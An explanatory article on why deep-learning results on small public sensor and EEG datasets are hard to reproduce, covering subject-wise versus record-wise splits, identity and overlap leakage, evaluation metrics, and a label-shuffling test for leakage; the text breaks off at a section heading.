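# Reproducibility of deep-learning results on small public datasets with few subjects

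## Small public datasets and how models are tested on them

A deep-learning model is a neural network that learns its own features from raw measurements. It can take a few seconds of motion from a wrist sensor, or of voltage from the scalp, and output a label such as "walking" or "seizure". Researchers often train and compare these models on public datasets, and several of the most popular ones hold recordings from only four to thirty people. Each person contributes hundreds or thousands of short examples, so a dataset looks much bigger than it is. Published results on these datasets are hard to reproduce because a score can change a lot when the model is tested on a different person, and it comes out too high when information about the test data reaches the training process.

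Most of the examples come from human activity recognition and electroencephalography (EEG). Human activity recognition uses accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation. EEG measures the voltages that neurons produce on the scalp. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) puts typical EEG signals at 5 to 20 microvolts, while a blink often produces 100 to 200. Researchers use EEG for tasks such as detecting epileptic seizures and building brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), in which a person imagines a movement and a computer infers which one.

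### From nine people to one score

PAMAP2 is a widely used activity dataset. *PAMAP2 Physical Activity Monitoring* (Reiss, 2012) describes how nine people wore motion sensors on the wrist, chest and ankle, plus a heart-rate monitor, while following a protocol of 12 activities. Some also did a few optional activities. The motion sensors took 100 readings a second. The files hold 3,850,505 rows, or a little under 11 hours of recording, and each row has a timestamp, an activity label and 52 measurements.

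The nine subjects were eight men and one woman, aged 23 to 31, according to *BenchHAR* (2026). The dataset's card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, lists one left-handed person. The group is not representative of the general population, and a researcher who holds out the woman for testing trains the network only on men.

A network of this kind needs inputs of a fixed size, so researchers cut the recordings into windows. At 100 readings a second, a two-second window is a grid of 200 time steps by 52 channels, labelled with the activity going on at that time. With 50% overlap, a new window starts every second and shares half its measurements with the one before. In *HARENA*, a benchmark that prepares 29 activity datasets in the same way, Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) obtained 19,266 such windows from PAMAP2, or 12,786 when the windows were three seconds long. *Learning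 Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) used one-minute windows from eight of the people and eight activities, which gave 486.

The analyst largely chooses how many windows a dataset has, but the number of people is fixed when the data are recorded. Because windows from one person resemble each other, the effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would give the same precision) is smaller than the number of windows.

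Training starts from random weights. The network labels a batch of windows, a loss function measures how wrong the labels are, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. One pass through all the training windows is an epoch. After some number of epochs, the researcher runs the network on windows it did not train on, compares its labels with the true ones, and publishes the result as the model's score.

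### How many people, how many windows

The table below lists the number of people and the number of windows in seven public datasets. The window counts for the five motion datasets come from Burzer and colleagues and are for two-second windows with 50% overlap. The numbers of people match the datasets' own pages, which are Reiss's page for PAMAP2 and the UCI Machine Learning Repository's pages for the other four, *OPPORTUNITY Activity Recognition* (2012), *Daily and Sports Activities* (2013), *MHEALTH* and *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012). The EEG figures come from *Review of the BCI Competition IV* (Tangermann, Müller and colleagues, 2012) and *Siena Scalp EEG Database* (Detti, 2020).

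| Dataset | People | What they did | Windows | Windows per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 4 | Morning routine in a mock studio flat | 18,280 | 4,570 |
| DSADS | 8 | 19 daily and sports activities | 36,480 | 4,560 |
| PAMAP2 | 9 | 12 protocol activities | 19,266 | 2,141 |
| BCI Competition IV-2a | 9 | Imagined moving a hand, the feet or the tongue | 5,184 trials | 576 |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 12 exercises and daily activities | 6,684 | 668 |
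| Siena epilepsy EEG | 14 | Stayed in bed under observation; 47 seizures | No standard cut (about 128 hours) | – |
| UCI-HAR | 30 | 6 activities with a phone at the waist | 12,596 | 420 |

Of these datasets, UCI-HAR has the most people but fewer windows than Opportunity, which has four people. DSADS has the most windows, from eight people. It is distributed as 9,120 five-second segments, and cutting the same recordings into two-second windows quadruples that number.

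Papers can differ even on how many people a dataset includes. *Confidence-driven Gradient Modulation for Multimodal Human Activity Recognition* (2025) lists 12 participants for Opportunity, while the dataset's own page lists four. Burzer, King and colleagues (2025) listed nine people for MotionSense in *WHAR Datasets*, a software library for loading activity data, but the same team's 2026 benchmark lists 24. The name WISDM covers two separate datasets, one with 36 people and one with 51. Readers who want to know how many people a score is based on should therefore check the experiment itself rather than rely on the dataset's name.

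### Why the same recordings stay in use

Collecting data takes a lot of work, and labelling is often the hardest part. *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) calls the lack of labels the primary bottleneck in collecting activity data. The UCI-HAR team filmed every session and labelled the recordings by hand from the video. Opportunity required a furnished room with sensors on the body, on a dozen objects, and in the drawers and doors. Researchers cannot schedule epileptic seizures, so the Siena team recorded about 128 hours in hospital to capture 47 of them, and an expert clinician reviewed each patient's data to classify the seizures.

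Medical recordings also raise privacy questions. For the Siena epilepsy recordings, Detti reports ethics committee approval, written consent from each patient, and the removal of identifying dates. PhysioNet, an archive of medical signals, replaced patients' information and dates with surrogates in another set of epilepsy recordings, CHB-MIT. A hospital must take these steps before posting its files, and once a team has done the work, many others reuse the data. PhysioNet counts 131 publications that cite the Siena data.

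Free access to data matters most to people who have no equipment to record their own. Tangermann and colleagues saw their competition data as a way for specialists in signal processing and machine learning to work on brain signals without having a device to record them.

The last reason for reusing old datasets is to compare new network designs with earlier ones. *The Opportunity challenge* introduced its dataset because the field had no established benchmarks and groups seldom shared data. The dataset is now widely used, perhaps too widely. Of the 16 network designs that Burzer and colleagues examined, 13 had published results on Opportunity and 11 on PAMAP2. *Foundation models for movement data* (2026) still tests on PAMAP2, which dates from 2012.

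Some datasets are larger, such as Capture-24. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* analysed a selection of it with 151 people, more than 2,400 hours of wrist recordings and only four activity classes. Burzer and colleagues left Capture-24 out of their benchmark because its size would have limited how many other datasets they could evaluate.

### Training, validation and test data

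In a careful experiment, the researcher divides the data into three parts. The network adjusts its weights on the *training data*. The researcher uses the *validation data* to make decisions along the way and the *test data* only at the end, to compute the score.

Many of those decisions concern *hyperparameters*, the settings that a researcher chooses and training does not adjust. Examples are the batch size, the number of layers and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Researchers also decide when to stop training. A network that trains for too long begins to memorise its training windows and does worse on others. *Early stopping* ends the run once the score on the validation data no longer improves, but two reasonable stopping rules can select different networks. In their 2026 benchmark, Burzer and colleagues stopped after 10 epochs without improvement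 in the validation macro-F1 (a score defined below) and went back to the best version. For *WHAR Datasets*, the same team had waited 15 epochs and used the validation loss instead.

A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. Changing the seed gives a somewhat different network from the same data and settings.

With few people, a single division into training and test data wastes data, and the score depends heavily on who is in the test part. In *cross-validation*, the researcher instead divides the data into parts, or *folds*, holds each one out in turn as test data, trains a fresh network on the rest, and averages the scores. When each fold holds one person, the method is called leave-one-subject-out cross-validation (LOSO). On PAMAP2, LOSO requires training nine networks, each tested on the one person left out of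 its training data. Leave-N-subjects-out holds out groups of people, which saves computing time on larger datasets. UCI-HAR comes with a fixed division, with a random 70% of the volunteers (21 people) in the training data and the other nine in the test data.

### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1

*Accuracy* is the share of windows that the model labels correctly. It is misleading when one class is much more common than another. Suppose 90 of 100 EEG windows are normal and 10 contain a seizure. A model that labels every window normal has 90% accuracy but finds no seizures. A second model that finds 8 of the 10 seizure windows and raises 8 false alarms also makes 10 mistakes, so its accuracy is also 90%.

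*Balanced accuracy* distinguishes the two models. It is the average of a model's recall on each class, where recall is the share of that class the model finds. The first model gets (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. The second finds 82 of the 90 normal windows and 8 of the 10 seizure windows, so it gets (91% + 80%)/2, or about 86%.

*Macro-F1* also takes account of precision, the share of windows given a label that really belong to that class. For each class,

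$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the windows of the class that the model found, $FP$ the windows it wrongly assigned to the class, and $FN$ the ones it missed. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes. For the second model, the seizure class gets 16/(16 + 8 + 2) = 0.62 and the normal class 164/(164 + 2 + 8) = 0.94, which average to 0.78.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
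|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "normal" | 90% | 50% | 0.47 |
| Finds 8 of 10 seizure windows, 8 false alarms | 90% | 86% | 0.78 |

The second model's macro-F1 is lower than its balanced accuracy because half of its seizure alarms are false. Those 8 false alarms barely lower its balanced accuracy because they are a small share of the 90 normal windows.

Scores on different scales should not be ranked together. Tangermann and colleagues scored BCI Competition IV-2a by kappa, which sets chance performance at zero. The winning entry reached a kappa of 0.57, which corresponds to roughly 68% accuracy when four classes are equally common.

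### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Researchers use the word "reproducible" for at least three different things:

- **Rerun:** the same code and the same data give the same number.
- **Reimplementation:** an independent team writes its own code and gets a similar number.
- **New people:** the finding holds for people outside the dataset.

The literature has names for all of these, but papers define the names differently, so the plain descriptions are safer. If a team rewrites a model's code and tests it on PAMAP2 again, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, call that a test of replicability. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, calls it a test of robustness and uses "replicable" when the data are new.

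Reruns fail mostly because of poor reporting, such as a missing seed, an unstated software version or an unreleased preprocessing script. Even when all the details and code are available, the last digits can differ. Raff and colleagues point out that different hardware and software do not always give identical results for the same arithmetic. A successful rerun is also weak evidence that the result is correct. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that an error in the code or a bias in the data will recur when the result is reproduced.

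To reproduce a result, a second team needs to know how the first windowed and preprocessed the data and tuned the model. If it has to guess, it is running a different experiment. Burzer and colleagues trained two published networks with their 2025 library without tuning. They approximately reproduced the published results, but warned that their scores were not directly comparable with those of papers that tune each model or prepare the data differently. Comparisons between models are even harder to reproduce, because a small lead can disappear when the random seed changes. In 2012, Tangermann and colleagues cautioned that an improvement on their competition's results might be random fluctuation. Two teams can also agree on a wrong score if both put windows from the same person into training and test data. Identity leakage, in which the network recognises people it saw in training, then inflates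 both scores.

Users of a model care whether a finding holds for new people, and nearly every step of the evaluation can make the answer unreliable. Splitting and windowing can put test people, or even the same measurements, into the training data. Tuning on the test data selects settings that happen to suit those few people. Tangermann and colleagues anticipated this when they published the competition's test labels, and asked researchers not to use the test data while designing a method. Even without these faults, an experiment has only nine or ten people, so the choice of whom to hold out and the uncertainty of the score also matter. Evidence from other datasets helps because it covers other people and other sensors.

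Razmara and colleagues recommend testing on held-out people when the aim is a general model, and testing within each person when the aim is a personal one. BCI Competition IV-2a originally tested personal models. Entrants trained on a person's recordings from one day and predicted the same person's imagined movements on another. A good score on that test is evidence that a model works for a known user on a new day, but not that it works for someone outside the dataset's nine subjects.

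## Keeping each person's data on one side of the split

A *subject-wise split* puts all of a person's windows in either the training data or the test data. A *record-wise split* assigns windows at random, regardless of whom they came from, so almost everyone has windows in both. Because of this identity leakage, a model can reach 99% accuracy by recognizing people, without having learned anything useful about a disease.

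### Four walkers

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use an imaginary test for Parkinson's disease to explain the problem. The model's only input is walking speed. One healthy person always walks at 1.0 metres per second and the other at 0.4, while one patient always walks at 0.6 and the other at 0.2. Each person contributes ten records.

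Suppose the researcher splits subject-wise and the model uses a sensible rule, such as labelling as ill anyone slower than 0.5 metres per second. It is right about the fast healthy walker and the slow patient but wrong about the other two, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. A model that copies the label of the closest speed in its training data gets all four wrong, because each walker's nearest neighbour belongs to the other group.

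Now suppose the researcher splits record-wise. When the model labels one record of the healthy person who walks at 0.4, the training data includes that person's nine other records, which all have the speed 0.4 and the label "healthy". No patient walks at exactly that speed. The same goes for the other three people, so the accuracy of a model that copies the label of the record with the closest speed rises from 0% to 100%. The model has only learned to identify these four people, which gives it no basis for labeling a fifth.

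Together, the many features in a window of movement, voice or EEG data can identify a person as well as a constant walking speed would if each person had one. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* reports that classifiers trained on a record-wise split correctly identified which child made a movement every time.

### Why the bias is largest with few people

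To see what drives the bias, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people with a simple formula:

$$x = aD + bP + cR + dS$$

Here $x$ is the value of one feature in one record. The disease effect $D$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. $P$ is a random number that stays the same in all of a person's records, so it can identify that person. $R$ changes randomly from record to record, and $S$ is a random shift that everyone shares. The constants $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ set the size of each part.

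The researchers fixed $a$ at 0.5, so that patients and healthy people differ by 1 on average, and $d$ at 0.1. They varied $b$ and $c$ between 0 and 2. Each simulated dataset had 4 to 32 people, half of them ill, with 100 records per person and 10 features per record. The researchers trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on half the data and tested them on the other half. They also tested each forest on ten newly simulated people to find its true error.

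The subject-wise error was close to the true error, while the record-wise error was far too low. With four people, increasing the differences between people ($b$) made the subject-wise error much worse but did not change the record-wise error. The gap between the two errors narrowed as the number of people grew, although the record-wise error was still too low with 32 people.

The formula shows why. If the training data hold $k$ patients and $k$ healthy people, the two groups differ on each feature by the disease effect of 1, plus a chance difference with a standard deviation of $b\sqrt{2/k}$. When $b = 1$, this standard deviation is as large as the disease effect with two people per group, and falls to 0.35 with 16 per group. The chance difference is specific to these people, so it helps the model as much as the disease effect does if they reappear in the test data, but misleads the model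 when the test data contain new people. Saeb and colleagues give another reason: people are harder to tell apart when there are more of them.

### How large the gap is on real recordings

Saeb and colleagues also compared the two splits on a version of the UCI-HAR phone data, with 10,299 records from 30 people. They drew 2, 10 or 30 people at a time and repeated the training 100 times. With the subject-wise split, a random forest mislabelled 27% of the records when trained on one person and tested on another. The error fell to 9% with 30 people in two folds and to about 7% with one person per fold. With the record-wise split, the error was about 2% regardless of the number of people, which on its own would suggest that two people are enough to build an activity recogniser.

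Everyone in these data performs all six activities, so knowing who a person is does not reveal the label. The forest gains because it was trained on examples of that person walking and sitting. Some of the gain in such experiments can also come from overlap leakage, where neighbouring windows share measurements.

When each person has only one label, the gap can be much larger. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) trained a published convolutional neural network (CNN) design, which slides small learned filters along the signal, to detect Alzheimer's disease. Their data came from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 who reported memory problems but showed no measurable impairment. They cut the recordings into non-overlapping two-second windows. The network labelled 99.8% of the test windows correctly with a record-wise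 split and 53.0% with a subject-wise split. The 95% confidence interval for the subject-wise accuracy was 43.1% to 64.8%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

Brookshire and colleagues also trained another published network to detect seizures in the Siena recordings of 14 people. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1% when each person's data was kept on one side of the split, a loss of 14 points compared with 47 for the earlier network. The loss was smaller because the network couldn't detect seizures just by identifying the person. They had matched each person's seizure data with an equal length of normal EEG, so a model that could only identify the person would score 50%.

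The network could still learn to recognize a particular person's seizures, or even a particular seizure. The team cut the 47 seizures, which lasted about a minute on average, into 1.5-second windows, so a typical seizure supplied about 40 windows. A random split puts most of those in the training data and the rest in the test data. The two experiments also used different networks and inputs, so the kind of label may not explain the whole difference.

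Researchers often cut three-dimensional brain scans into flat slices and treat them as separate examples, much as they do with windows. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) took scans of 200 people and gave each person a random label, "Alzheimer's" or "healthy", unrelated to their actual health. Three CNNs scored 94% to 96% when the team split the slices at random, and 49% to 53% when it split them by person. Because the labels were random, the networks could learn only which person each slice came from.

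With the true labels, the effect of dataset size was the reverse of what one would want:

| Alzheimer's scans, true labels | Split by slice | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 94–99% | 66–69% |
| 34 people (average of ten random selections) | 99% | 54–57% |

With fewer people, the networks got worse at recognising the disease, but their leaky scores stayed the same or went up. Yagis and colleagues note that their networks overfitted heavily under the subject-wise split, so better training might have narrowed the gap. The result with random labels still holds, because no amount of training could help a network predict random labels for new people.

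Identity leakage can also explain why another team fails to reproduce a result. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes an attempt to repeat a study that had reported accuracies above 99% from functional brain scans. When the second team split the data by person, its scores were far below the published ones. When it put slices from the same person on both sides of the split, its scores came much closer, although the best was only 89.9%. This suggests, but does not prove, that the original study split by slice.

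### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have the same problem. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, tested three kinds of model on three public datasets: a CNN, a set of decision trees that used hand-designed features, and a model built on REVE. REVE is an EEG *foundation model*, a large network trained on a lot of varied data so that others can reuse it. It turned each five-second window into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier assigned the label. In the table, the first number in each cell is the accuracy with a record-wise split and the second is the accuracy with a subject-wise split.

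| Dataset | People | CNN | Decision trees | REVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSU (Moscow) | 84 | 85% → 81% | 95% → 82% | 96% → 83% |
| RepOD (Warsaw) | 28 | 86% → 58% | 97% → 65% | 98% → 73% |
| SU-SZ (Budapest) | 77 | 80% → 68% | 94% → 65% | 89% → 59% |

Eight of the nine drops were statistically significant; the exception was the CNN on the Moscow data. On the Budapest data, the CNN ranks last of the three models with a record-wise split but first with a subject-wise one. The subject-wise scores varied by 9 to 13 points between folds, so the CNN may not be the best of the three, but the record-wise ranking is clearly unreliable. Racz and Csukly did not tune their models, and tuning would probably raise the subject-wise scores.

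The team also found that, in all three datasets, windows from one person were significantly closer to each other than to the average for that person's diagnostic group. When they plotted the hand-designed features in two dimensions, each person's windows formed a tight cluster, while patients and healthy people were mixed together. A model that fits the easiest pattern in such data will learn to tell individuals apart before it learns to tell patients from healthy people.

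Pretraining on other people's EEG does not remove these fingerprints. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) tested the output of BIOT, another EEG foundation model, without further training. An identification test matched windows to people using reference recordings of the candidates, and scored 0.916 out of 1. It scored 0.816 when there was a time gap between the recordings.

A larger dataset doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram* (Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) used 124,427 pairs of blood pressure readings and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 7,412 people who had measured themselves at home. Several earlier studies had reported that a model could estimate blood pressure from the ECG alone, some with correlations around 0.9 between estimated and measured values.

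With a subject-wise split, Mousavi and colleagues found correlations of only 0.29 to 0.38. For men's systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), the best model was off by 11.8 mmHg on average, compared with 12.3 mmHg for always predicting the average of the training data. They concluded that the ECG is not a reliable way to estimate blood pressure.

With a record-wise split, the correlations rose to between 0.56 and 0.65. Some people had many records, in one case 3,689, which gives a model many chances to learn their usual blood pressure. However, the team used at most six records per person in the subject-wise test and all of them in the record-wise test, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

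When people have several recordings, splitting the data by recording can still put the same person on both sides. In *Region-Specific Information-Theoretic Feature Representation of Wearable Plantar Insole Signals*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 306 recordings from pressure-sensing insoles worn by 165 people to detect Parkinson's disease. Their best accuracy was 96.7% when they split the data by gait cycle, 93.4% when they split it by recording, and 84.8% when they split it by person.

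Splitting the data by subject lowers accuracy more for some models than for others. *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* compared six families of models on 121 children. The traditional models, which used hand-designed features, lost more than 24 points of accuracy with a subject-wise split. A small CNN reached 72.7% on new children. Racz and Csukly's decision trees also lost more accuracy than their CNN on all three datasets, so using a simpler method does not prevent the drop.

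### How many published studies have this problem

Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes, and found that 28 had split their data record-wise. The median error in those papers was 5.6%, compared with 13.0% in the papers that split subject-wise. Other researchers cited both groups of papers about equally often, so the field did not treat the record-wise results as less reliable.

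Brookshire and colleagues looked at 63 papers, all from 2018 or later, that used deep learning to detect disorders from EEG. Saeb and colleagues had already published their warning by then, but only 17 of the papers clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split. More recently, Racz and Csukly checked 95 papers on schizophrenia and EEG, and *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (2026) checked 28 studies of stress.

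| Survey | Papers | Same people on both sides | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues: phones and wearables | 62 | 28 | Left out of the count |
| Brookshire and colleagues: EEG disorders | 63 | 39, plus 3 that used both splits | 4 |
| Racz and Csukly: EEG and schizophrenia | 95 | 41 | 13 |
| *Machine Learning Frameworks*: wearables and stress | 28 | 13 did not explicitly address the problem | – |

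These surveys cover different fields and use different criteria, so they can't show whether practice is improving. Brookshire and colleagues' count also includes some papers that did nothing wrong, because they put a study in the record-wise group if it trained a separate model for each patient, as several of the seizure papers did. They also included papers that described dividing recordings into segments but didn't mention keeping each person's segments on one side of the split.

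Comparing scores between papers gives only a rough measure of how much leakage inflates accuracy, because the papers also differ in their data and methods. Six of the schizophrenia papers tried both splits on the same data. Their average accuracy fell from 99.0% to 88.1% when they split by person, though Racz and Csukly note that none of the six attributed the drop to leakage.

*The AHEPA EEG benchmark* (Miltiadous, Ntetska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies that all used the same recordings of 88 people. It placed 22 of them in its lowest category for rigour, most often because windows from one person could end up on both sides of the split or because of related faults such as selecting features on all the data. The average accuracy for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people was 90.8% across all the studies and 82.1% in the most rigorous ones. Deep and hybrid models had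 the highest published scores, but traditional methods did about as well in the most rigorous studies, so anyone choosing a model from the published scores alone would have been relying partly on leakage.

### Testing for identity leakage

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, developed a test that shows how much of a record-wise score comes from recognising people. It works as follows:

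1. Train and test the model with a record-wise split and note the score.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people, but give all of a person's records the same new label. One patient might become "healthy" in every record, while a healthy person becomes "ill" in every record.
3. Train and test the model again with the shuffled labels and a record-wise split.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and look at the range of scores.

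Shuffling the labels among people breaks the link between the measurements and the disease, but each person still has the same label in the training and test data. A model that can't recognise people should therefore score no better than chance on average, so scores well above chance mean that the model is recognising people.

Comparing the original score with the shuffled scores then tests whether the model has learned anything more. If the original score lies in the middle of the shuffled scores, there is no sign that the model has learned about the disease. The share of shuffled runs that match or beat the original score serves as a p-value.

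Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to voice recordings that 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without had made on their phones. They scored a random forest by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient's recording above a randomly chosen healthy person's. Random guessing would score 0.5. Over 1,000 shuffles of the labels, the scores centred on 0.95, and the score with the true labels fell in the middle of them. The test therefore gave no evidence that the model detected Parkinson's disease, although the score alone would have looked excellent.

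The same team also analyzed data from a screen-tapping task. Again the shuffled scores were well above 0.5, but the true score was higher than nearly all of them, so that model had also learned something about the disease. When the team used more people, up to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping, the shuffled scores fell, as expected from Saeb and colleagues' simulation.

The test needs one label per person, so it does not work directly for activity recognition or seizure detection, where each person has several. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that a restricted form of shuffling might work there, but leave it for later research. The test also needs enough people. With two patients and two healthy people, there are only six ways to assign the labels, including the true one. The researcher also has to retrain the model for every shuffle, which is quick for a random forest and slow for a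 large network. But even one shuffle can be informative, as in Yagis and colleagues' experiment with random labels, which was essentially a single round of this test.

A quicker check is to train the network to identify the person each record came from, as the autism researchers did. If it succeeds, the data contain enough information for identity leakage. This does not show that the diagnostic model uses that information, so they also shuffled the labels, and the record-wise scores stayed above chance.

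Anyone who can run the code can also compare the two splits directly, if the dataset identifies people correctly. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* describes a dataset that reuses numbers for different people in its patient and control folders. The researchers had to combine the folder name with the number to give each person a unique label. The opposite mistake, listing one person under two numbers, is worse for this purpose because a split that looks subject-wise can then put that person on both sides.

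### The case against always splitting by person

Max Little, a reviewer of Saeb and colleagues' paper, thought its advice was too simple. The journal published his objection in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), along with the views of a second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb's team.

Little starts from the cross-validation assumption that training and test records are independent draws from the same distribution. If each record is produced by picking a person at random and then drawing from that person's own distribution, the records cluster by person but are still independent draws. A record-wise split leaves the same mix of people on both sides, so the assumption holds. A subject-wise split removes whole clusters from the training data, so the two sides have different distributions.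 The model may also *underfit*, or fail to capture the relationship between the measurements and the label. On this view, a low subject-wise score might be due to the people missing from the training data rather than the removal of identity leakage.

Little supported this with voice data from people with Parkinson's disease. On the feature tested, each person's values had a significantly different distribution from everyone else's, but successive values from one person were almost uncorrelated (average correlation 0.06). The data therefore looked more like independent draws from separate clusters than like the dependent records usually cited as the reason for splitting by person.

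Saeb's team replied that a diagnostic model will be used on new patients, so it should be tested on new patients too. If the researchers recruited people at random from the population, those held out fairly represent future patients. The team added that with a record-wise split and a small group, a model could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. In Little's model, a record-wise split correctly estimates how well the classifier will do on more records from the same people. But a clinic sees people from outside that group, each of whom is a new cluster. Splitting by person does create a mismatch between training and test data, but the same mismatch will arise when doctors use the classifier. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) makes the same distinction with a simulation of 30 people and 20 windows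 each. Accuracy was 97.0% for new windows from people who were mostly in the training data and 71.0% for new people. Both figures are correct, but only the second estimates accuracy for new patients.

Varoquaux put the choice in mathematical terms. Let $y$ be the label, $X$ the measurements, $Z$ the person they come from and $e$ random noise:

$$y = f(X, Z) + e$$

If the model will be used on new people, the researcher wants its average error over all the values $Z$ might take, so each person's data must stay on one side of the split. If the model will be used on someone whose earlier data it was trained on, the researcher wants its error given $Z$, so that person's data should be in both the training and the test sets.

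Chaibub Neto and colleagues saw signs of underfitting with subject-wise splits, and they recommend recruiting more people to reduce it. But that underfitting can't explain an AUC of 0.95 with record-wise splits when the labels are random. Saeb's simulation also counts against the underfitting argument, since its subject-wise error was close to the true error on new people, though Little called the simulation a toy model built to show the effect.

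A subject-wise split does not remove other misleading patterns, as Little pointed out. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age and still do well on new people from the same study. Little's concern was that researchers would trust such a result because it came from the recommended split.

In studies of *imagined speech*, people think of a word or sound and a model tries to identify it from their EEG. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) analysed KaraOne, a dataset in which 14 people responded to prompts that were either whole words or single speech sounds. A model could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with a score of 0.84, so any comparison with more whole-word prompts in one group could succeed without decoding speech. When the researchers kept only the single sounds, an apparently significant imagined-speech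 effect disappeared. Splitting the data by person would not have revealed this problem, because the prompts differed in the same way for everyone.

Some researchers report scores from both record-wise and subject-wise splits. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three samples each, calls this the best current practice, arguing that a record-wise split gives a score that is too high and a subject-wise split one that is too low. Comparing the two scores is useful for finding leakage, which is why Little recommended it. But the true accuracy may be far from the midpoint. In Yagis and colleagues' experiment with random labels, the record-wise split gave about 95% and the subject-wise split about 50%, and the true accuracy was 50%.

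### When the same person can be on both sides

Some models are meant for the people whose data they were trained on. A phone might learn how its owner walks, or a doctor might follow one patient's symptoms over time. A brain–computer interface usually starts with a calibration session, in which the user imagines movements on cue so the system can learn their signals. In these cases, as in BCI Competition IV-2a, the training data should include data from the test person.

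A random split is still wrong here, because it lets the model train on recordings from after the moment it has to predict. Saeb's team argued in their reply to Little that a test of predictions about a patient's future health must not use knowledge of that future. Razmara and colleagues add that EEG trials recorded close together share slow drifts, the state of the electrode contacts and the person's background brain activity. They therefore recommend holding out whole blocks or sessions when testing within one person.

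The table lists the appropriate test for each of four common uses. Varoquaux gives an example of the last use, a study that left out entire hospitals or scanning sites to see whether diagnosis from brain images would also work at those sites.

| Who the model is for | What to hold out | Is the test person in the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| New people, with no calibration | Whole people | No |
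| A known user | That user's later sessions | Yes |
| A new user after a short calibration | Everything the user records after the calibration | Only the calibration data |
| People at a new hospital | Whole hospitals | No |

Some studies test a model both on people whose data it was trained on and on new people. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) reports separate results for these two cases, using datasets of 23 and 11 drivers. In the first case, the researchers used five-fold cross-validation within each driver's recording. Some test windows therefore came before some training windows, which makes the test easier than predicting a later drive.

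A personal model also has a practical drawback. Brookshire and colleagues point out that a seizure detector built for one patient needs a large set of that patient's recordings with the seizures already labelled.

The names of these tests can be confusing. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling* uses "intra-subject" for testing within each person separately. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of deep-learning methods, uses "subject-dependent" for pooling everyone's windows and splitting them at random, and calls this method fundamentally flawed for clinical EEG. Other papers may use "subject-dependent" for personal models, so readers need to check which windows the researchers held out.

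## Cutting recordings into windows that share no data

Test scores can be too high if training and test windows share measurements, or come from moments so close together that the windows are nearly identical. This *overlap leakage* can happen even when a person's recordings rightly belong in both the training and the test data. It also affects record-wise splits of many people's data, where it adds to identity leakage.

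### How often windows overlap

Suppose a researcher cuts a recording into two-second windows that start every second, then randomly puts 80% of them in the training data and 20% in the test data. Each window shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after it. A test window in the middle of the recording shares nothing with the training data only if both neighbours are also test windows, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The share of test windows that have measurements in common with a training window is therefore

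$$1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$$

In 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8), both neighbours are training windows, so the network has already trained on every measurement in the test window.

If windows are split at random, a fraction $q$ of them are test windows, and each window overlaps $m$ others, then the share of test windows that overlap at least one training window is $1 - q^m$. With 50% overlap, each window overlaps two others, so ten-fold cross-validation gives 99%. Five-second windows that start every 0.2 seconds overlap 48 others each, so almost every test window shares data with the training set. The nearest neighbours of each window contain 4.8 of its 5 seconds.

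*Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) lists 18 activity-recognition papers from 2017 to 2023 that cut recordings into windows and then split the windows at random. Several of these papers also report lower scores with leave-one-subject-out evaluation, but attribute the drop entirely to differences in how people move.

### Why windows without overlap can still leak

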